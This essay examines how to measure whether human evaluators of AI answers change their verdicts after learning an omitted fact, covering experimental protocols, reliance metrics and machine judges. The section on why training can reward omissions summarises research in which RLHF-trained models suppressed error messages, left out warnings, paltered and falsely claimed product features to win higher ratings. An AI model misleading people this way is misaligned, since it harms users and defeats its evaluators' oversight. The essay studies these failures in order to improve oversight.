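Suppose approving an unacceptable answer causes 5 units of harm and rejecting an acceptable one causes 1. If an evaluator is 90% sure an answer is acceptable, the expected harm is 0.5 from approving it and 0.9 from rejecting it, so they should approve. The two are equal at a confidence of 83%, which is the cautious evaluator's cut-off.

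Now suppose a fact has a one in four chance of lowering the evaluator's confidence to 60%, and otherwise raises it to 100%. At 60%, the expected loss is 2 units from approving and 0.6 from rejecting, so changing the verdict avoids a loss of 1.4. This happens a quarter of the time, so the fact is worth 0.35 units. If both mistakes caused a loss of 1 unit, the evaluator would still approve at 60%, and the same fact would be worth nothing. With losses of 5 and 1, a fact that settled the question would be worth 0.5 units, which is also the most anyone should spend on checking the answer for omissions.

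These figures assume that evaluators use facts as well as possible. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information this way but notes that people may misinterpret a signal or give it the wrong weight. Researchers can estimate the actual benefit from the flips recorded in an experiment. Suppose every first verdict was an approval. With 18% corrective and 5% harmful flips, the benefit is 0.18 × 5 − 0.05 × 1, or 0.85 units per answer. With the shares reversed, it is 0.05 × 5 − 0.18 × 1, or 0.07 units. In the second case, the flips would lower accuracy by 13 points but still prevent slightly more harm than they caused.

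### A random fact or the most damaging one

Suppose an answer omits ten relevant facts. One of them would flip 60% of verdicts, and each of the other nine would flip 2%. An experimenter who reveals one fact at random will find an average flip rate of 7.8%, while an experimenter who always reveals the most damaging fact will find 60%.

Choosing a fact at random estimates how often a verdict would change if an evaluator happened to learn one more relevant fact. The result depends heavily on which facts are listed. If the researchers add ten minor facts that flip no verdicts, the average falls to 3.9%, even though the answer and evaluators are the same. Choosing the most damaging fact estimates how often a determined critic could overturn the verdict. This estimate doesn't change when minor facts are added, but it is a poor guide to what evaluators would ordinarily encounter.

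The most damaging fact is hard to identify. Researchers could ask someone to pick it, but that person may choose wrong. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026), language models answered yes-or-no questions using several documents from the web. Naphade asked one of the models, Llama-3.1-70B, which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed the documents one at a time to check. The model had picked the right document for only 26% of 200 questions. People may be better at predicting what would change their minds, but researchers shouldn't assume so.

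The alternative is to test each fact on a different group of evaluators, since nobody can unlearn a fact before judging the next one. But the highest flip rate observed this way tends to be an overestimate. Suppose each of ten facts really flips 10% of verdicts and researchers test each on 20 people. By chance, the highest of the ten observed rates will average about 21%. To avoid this, researchers can use one set of evaluators to identify the most damaging fact and a new set to measure its flip rate.

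Evaluators should see the fact only once. Naphade tested four models with documents that all opposed their initial answers. Different documents flipped 63% to 68% of the answers, while several paraphrases of a single document flipped 70% to 77%. If people respond similarly, repeating the warfarin warning in different words could raise the flip rate without adding information.

### A protocol for measuring flip rates

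An experiment that puts all this together could work as follows:

1. Researchers draw a random sample from a defined set of answers, such as the health answers a chatbot gave in one month. Before anyone judges them, they grade each answer by how much harm a wrong verdict could do.
2. Two people who won't serve as evaluators independently list the relevant facts that each answer omits, including facts in its favour. They follow written rules about which sources to use, such as the official leaflet for a medicine. If one finds 12 facts and the other 10, with 8 in common, the total is probably at least 12 × 10 / 8, or 15, because people tend to find the same obvious facts.
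3. Another person checks that each fact is true and doesn't mislead without further context. Facts that matter only in combination, such as the warfarin interaction and the user's prescription, go into a single statement.
4. Evaluators judge the answer by choosing accept, reject or "cannot tell", and state how confident they are that it is acceptable, from 0 to 100.
5. Chance determines whether each evaluator then sees a random omitted fact, the most damaging one, a neutral statement or nothing. All the statements have the same introduction, and evaluators know how the researchers choose them.
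6. Evaluators immediately judge the answer again in the same way. Afterwards, everyone reports whether they already knew the omitted fact, so that researchers can analyse those cases separately in every group.
7. A separate group sees the omitted fact together with the answer from the start. As in the peer-review trial, its verdicts show whether people who learn the fact late revise their judgment far enough.

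Before collecting data, researchers should publish their cut-offs, their rule for choosing facts and their planned analysis. They should then report the raw and excess flip rates with confidence intervals, separate figures for answers that evaluators initially accepted and those they initially rejected, and the numbers of corrective and harmful flips.

Researchers should also report results separately for high-stakes and lower-stakes answers, because an average can hide the results that matter most. An excess flip rate of 12 points could combine 30 points for the one answer in ten with high stakes and 10 points for the rest. But with 200 evaluators in each group, only about 20 in each would have judged a high-stakes answer. If 45% of those flipped after the omitted fact and 15% after the neutral statement, the confidence interval for the 30-point difference would run from about 3 to 57 points.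 To get a useful estimate for high-stakes answers, researchers would have to include many more of them than a random sample contains, then weight the results to calculate the overall rate.

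## Whether flip rates could show how good human oversight is

Human oversight of AI means that people check what AI systems do and catch errors before they cause harm. How well this works is hard to judge from approvals alone, because an approval looks the same whether the evaluator knew everything relevant or almost nothing. Flip rates could help test it. An auditor would take a sample of verdicts, tell the evaluators one important fact that each answer left out, and ask them to judge again. If many verdicts changed from wrong to right, the evaluators had probably been approving answers on too little information.

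No published study appears to have audited a rating process this way, so the case for and against the idea rests on arguments and related experiments.

### The case for the test

The argument has four premises:

1. If one true, relevant fact turns a wrong verdict into a right one, the evaluator did not have enough information the first time.
2. An auditor can find such facts without a complete answer key.
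3. Comparing topics shows where evaluators lack information.
4. The test covers the evidence that evaluators had as well as their skill in using it.

An evaluator who makes a corrective flip was, almost by definition, missing information. The exception is an evaluator who knew the fact but didn't think of it, like a pharmacist who needs only a reminder about warfarin.

A flip test would have the advantage of not needing an answer key, since many questions to chatbots have no single correct answer. To show that the ibuprofen answer needed a warning, an auditor has to know about warfarin but does not have to write the ideal answer. A company could also use the results to decide where its evaluators need help. If corrective flips made up 15% of verdicts on medicines and 3% on travel, it could give its medical evaluators the official leaflets or hire pharmacists. A skilled doctor who approves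 clinical notes without seeing the transcript would still pass an exam, but a flip test could reveal that the doctor lacked the evidence to judge them.

### Why training can reward omissions

The test would be especially useful for verdicts used to train models, because RLHF can teach a model to leave out unfavourable facts if evaluators don't notice the omissions.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* gives the formal argument. It assumes an evaluator sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whatever seems better given that belief. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the evaluator had seen everything, so the model learns to maximise the apparent value of its work, which is the true value averaged over everything the evaluator thinks may have happened.

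The main theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. Under that assumption, if the behaviour that looks best is not actually the best, it must have at least one of two faults compared with the best behaviour. In deceptive inflation, evaluators overestimate the work more, which makes it look better. In overjustification, the model prevents evaluators from underestimating its work but makes the work worse by doing so.

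Both faults appear in an example about an AI agent that installs software. If the evaluator doesn't suspect that a log without error messages could hide a failure, the agent learns to suppress the messages. If the evaluator is too suspicious of short logs, the agent learns to produce a long one that the evaluator would rather not read.

The same can happen with medical advice. Suppose a model can see a user's prescriptions but the evaluator can't. An answer that warns about warfarin is worth 6 points. A shorter answer without the warning is worth 8 if the user doesn't take warfarin and 2 if they do. An evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance that the user needs the warning will value the shorter answer at 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2, or 7.4, which is more than 6. The model will learn to leave out the warning even for users who take warfarin. If the evaluator puts the chance above one in three, the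 model will learn to include the warning for everyone, which makes the answer 2 points worse for people who don't need it.

One remedy is to build the evaluator's beliefs into the training. In four simulated cases, standard RLHF never found the best action, while a version that used the evaluator's exact beliefs found it in three, once by luck. Developers don't normally know what evaluators believe about things the evaluators can't see. Flip experiments could reveal some of these beliefs, because they show how much a verdict depended on assuming that nothing was missing. But even knowing the beliefs exactly is not always enough, because some differences never affect anything the evaluator sees.

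Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, looked for this effect in two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, acting as shopping assistants. They measured paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. After RLHF, paltering rose by 57.8%, the largest increase among four kinds of misleading language. It also became more harmful. They scored a suitable product at the best price as 1, no purchase as 0 and an unsuitable product as −1. On this scale, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 points before RLHF and 0.89 after.

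Meanwhile, the share of responses with a perfect rating rose to more than 80%. A company that tracked only ratings would have concluded that its assistant was improving.

The training taught the assistants to make false claims as well as to omit facts. When a product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, Llama-3-8b said the product had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. The training feedback came from a language model that played the shoppers. Paltering rose much less on two other sets of questions, by 7.9% and 4.1%. It is also hard to identify. People who labelled the four kinds of misleading language agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance, though the machine judge matched the majority in 70% to 90% of cases. The experiment supports the theory, but its figures can't show how often current commercial models mislead by omission.

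In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues also tested a remedy. They showed evaluators a simulated outcome before asking them to rate the assistant. Ratings rose during training with both ordinary feedback and simulated outcomes, but the shoppers' real benefit rose only with simulated outcomes and fell below zero with ordinary feedback. The simulation doesn't use the assistant's description of the product, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. The method requires a credible simulation, however. It is easy to simulate a shopper discovering that a television lacks 8K resolution, but much harder to simulate what happens to a patient who follows advice about a medicine.

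### When few verdicts flip

A low flip rate may mean that the first verdicts were sound, that the evaluators were stubborn, or that the auditor chose unimportant facts.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) show that people can become more confident in a wrong answer while checking it. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing it was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. On average, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer after the research, even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Their final answers were right about 74% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone.

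These participants had to find the contrary evidence themselves. An auditor who states it outright would probably change more minds, but some evaluators might still explain it away.

A comparison with a group that sees the omitted facts from the start would show whether evaluators stubbornly stick to their first judgments, but it requires roughly twice as many evaluators. An auditor can also include some answers with omissions that independent experts consider disqualifying, to check whether the chosen facts matter enough. If few judgments flip even on these answers, unimportant facts don't explain the low flip rate. However, experts are expensive, and evaluators may start to recognise the test cases.

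### When many verdicts flip

A high flip rate could mean that evaluators were careless at first, that they are open to correction, or that they are suggestible. An evaluator who was only 60% sure of a verdict should often change it after learning something important. But in the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, when a single AI adviser argued against people's correct verdicts, people abandoned half of those verdicts.

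Auditors can separate these explanations by comparing how often judgments flip after the omitted fact is revealed with how often they flip after a neutral statement, and by counting corrective and harmful flips separately. But they need to know the right verdict to tell whether a flip is corrective, so the test still requires some of the correct verdicts it was meant to do without.

Even the number of corrective flips can be misleading. Suppose two teams each judge 1,000 answers, and an auditor then reveals one omitted fact about each answer.

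| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Right first verdicts | 900 | 700 |
| Corrective flips | 80 | 80 |
| Harmful flips | 20 | 20 |
| Flip rate | 10% | 10% |
| Right final verdicts | 960 | 760 |
| Share of wrong first verdicts corrected | 80% | 27% |

The teams have the same flip rate and the same number of corrective flips, but Team B makes three times as many mistakes at first, so it corrects a much smaller share of them. Its evaluators may be stubborn, or most of its mistakes may be unrelated to the facts the auditor revealed. For example, the team may be approving answers that contain false statements.

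Experts could tell the teams apart by checking each team's 100 flipped verdicts and a random sample of 100 from the 900 that didn't flip. In that sample, they would find about 2 mistakes for Team A and 24 for Team B. This would take 200 expert verdicts per team, a fifth of the 1,000 needed for a full answer key.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes a similar point about how often people follow an AI system's recommendations. If the system is right in two-thirds of cases and people follow it in two-thirds, their accuracy can range from 33.3%, if they override only right recommendations, to 100%, if they override only wrong ones.

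### True facts that mislead

An auditor could truthfully tell evaluators that ibuprofen can cause kidney failure. Many might then reject an answer that didn't mention this risk, unless they also learned that it is rare in healthy people who take a low dose for a few days. A flip rate measured without that context would be useless for judging how good their oversight is.

This risk would be lower if an independent auditor chose the facts by published rules, or if someone could defend the answer before the second verdict. But the auditor would need access to confidential data. A defence would add other information, so the result would no longer show the effect of one omitted fact.

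Any measure can also lose its value once people have a reason to improve their scores. If a company penalised evaluators whose verdicts flipped, they would learn to stand by their first verdicts. If it trained its models to produce fewer flips, the models might add unnecessary warnings to every answer. The company could avoid the first problem by never linking flips to pay. To avoid the second, it would also have to measure how useful the answers are, which would add expense.

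### When nobody knows what is missing

The auditor who lists the omitted facts has to know more than the evaluators. That is easy enough for a question about ibuprofen, because the leaflet lists the drug's interactions. It is much harder when an AI system writes a long computer program or a scientific argument that no available expert fully understands. If the auditor knows no more than the evaluators, the auditor will have few facts to reveal and few judgments will flip, so the test would make oversight look most reliable where it is weakest.

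AI suggestions about what to look for may not help people check an AI's answer. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, and this group was no more accurate than the other. For the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was only 55% for the questions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Current models would probably ask better questions than GPT-4, but people also use them for harder tasks, where their mistakes may be harder to find.

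Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people who consulted a language model answered more questions correctly than either people or the model did alone. On factual questions, longer conversations with the model were associated with lower accuracy. They suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. This strategy works as long as people know some things the model doesn't, but it doesn't involve finding the model's mistakes, and it helps less as models improve.

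Auditors can get around the lack of knowledge by giving non-expert evaluators questions that experts can answer and having the experts supply the omitted facts. This shows how well the evaluators judge answers that draw on knowledge they lack. But auditors then have to assume that the results also hold for questions the experts can't answer, and there may be no way to check.

### How it compares with other measures

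The closest existing measures come from research on appropriate reliance, which means following an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), people make a decision, see the AI's advice and decide again. The researchers then calculate two shares:

relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions that people correct after right advice / all wrong first decisions followed by right advice

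relative self-reliance = right first decisions that people keep despite wrong advice / all right first decisions followed by wrong advice

The first decision is essential. Without it, researchers can't tell whether someone followed good advice or had already reached the same conclusion.

Schemmer and colleagues tested these measures with 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the AI's advice was wrong. Some participants saw only the advice, while others also saw which words had influenced it.

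| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected after right advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Right decisions abandoned after wrong advice | 28.1% | 30.6% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People in the advice-only group kept 71.9% of their right decisions, which Schemmer and colleagues see as evidence that they could recognise wrong advice. But these people changed their minds about equally often whether the advice was right or wrong, so they may just have been reluctant to change. With the highlighted words, people corrected more wrong decisions without abandoning significantly more right ones. A single flip rate would have shown only that more people switched.

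A combined score can hide the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people were no better at rejecting wrong advice. They overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations apparently made people more willing to follow advice in general. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends measuring both how well people catch AI errors and how well they leave correct output alone.

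Researchers have not settled on a standard measure of whether people rely on AI appropriately. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies. Eight reported how often people switched after seeing AI advice, which doesn't show whether they were right to switch. Ten used relative AI reliance, which is how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct AI advice. Nine used relative self-reliance, which is how often people who were initially right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. In 20 of the studies, most or all participants were lay people or online crowd workers, so there is little evidence on what a good score would be for doctors or other experts.

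Schemmer's two measures count only cases where the person and the AI disagree at first. A flip test can cover cases where they agree at first, such as when an evaluator approves an incomplete answer. Learning the omitted fact then gives the evaluator a reason to reconsider.

| Measure | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on planted errors | Answers with known errors added | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
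| Agreement with experts | Expert verdicts on the same answers | Facts that the experts don't know either |
| Calibration | Confidence ratings and right verdicts | Ignorance, if evaluators admit they are unsure |
| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | First and final decisions, AI advice and right answers | Mistakes that people and the AI share |
| Corrective flip rate | Omitted facts, two verdicts and right verdicts for those that flip | Mistakes that the chosen facts don't reveal |

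Planted errors are probably best for comparing evaluators, because everyone can face the same errors and the right verdict is known. An omitted-fact test uses real answers with their real gaps, so it is better for finding out what evaluators lack in their everyday work.

### Whether machine judges could take the test

Machine judges would make the test far cheaper. They could also judge an answer with and without the omitted fact in separate sessions, so the first verdict wouldn't influence the second. But Malaviya and colleagues found in their experiment that added context affects human and machine judgments differently, so a machine's flip rate is not an estimate of the human rate.

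Machine judges also miss some important corrections. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted flaws in AI answers, including crucial omissions. In one example, a command that should delete only inactive users lost its final condition and would have deleted every user. A model then revised each answer twice, once with feedback about the flaw and once without. The researchers selected 205 cases in which only the revision with feedback fixed the flaw. A more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the corrected answer in 54.6% of them. That figure covers all four kinds of flaw, and some of the remaining verdicts may have been ties. When a smaller model made the revisions, the judge preferred the corrected answer 80.9% of the time.

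When the complaints came from real users, the judge preferred the corrected answer in only 34% of cases. This figure is less reliable because another automated check, which agreed only weakly with human annotators, determined which answers were corrected.

Models may also have trouble recognising corrections that they could not have made themselves. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the model that made the first set of revisions judge the smaller model's work. It chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the flaw without help, but only 72.2% when it had needed feedback. A machine judge might therefore be least reliable on the omissions that a similar model is likely to make.

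The flip rate also depends on the model. When Naphade gave four models the full set of documents on each question, with evidence for both sides, they changed between 10.4% and 21.5% of their answers. In a separate comparison of ten models, larger ones generally moved less. If a company replaced its machine judge with a larger model, the flip rate might fall even if the first verdicts were no better.

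Machine judges could still help select cases for people to test. A model could judge thousands of answers with and without facts they may have omitted, and human evaluators could then test the facts that changed the model's judgments most. They would also need to test a random sample of the rest to estimate how many important facts the model had overlooked.

### What an audit could and could not establish

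A company could use flip rates to compare two versions of its rating process. For example, it could give a random half of its evaluators the official medicine leaflets, then test both groups with the same omitted facts. If corrective flips made up 12% of verdicts without the leaflets and 4% with them, and experts found that first verdicts were also more accurate with the leaflets, the leaflets would probably be worth their cost. The company could repeat the test on other topics to decide where evaluators most need sources or specialist training.

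Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers include a few repeated items in their datasets to check evaluators' consistency. Developers could use the same sample for a flip test. A margin of error of 3 percentage points requires roughly 2,400 repeated verdicts, which would add 2.4% to the evaluators' work at a company that collects 100,000 verdicts a month. Finding the facts would be a larger expense. It is still unknown how much checking is enough, and Ghafouri and colleagues also don't know whether removing or discounting inconsistent ratings would produce better models.

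Flip rates would be a poor way to rank individual evaluators. Each would have only a few tested verdicts, and those who admit mistakes could look worse than those who never change their minds. Comparisons between companies would be just as doubtful unless the same auditor chose the answers and the omitted facts for each company.

A low flip rate also would not prove that a rating process is safe. If an auditor tested 1,000 randomly chosen approvals and none flipped, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, up to 30,000 of 10 million approvals could flip if the rater learned one omitted fact. This limit applies only to the kinds of fact that the auditor knew to reveal. If a model left out important information only in rare, high-stakes situations, a random sample might not include any of these cases.
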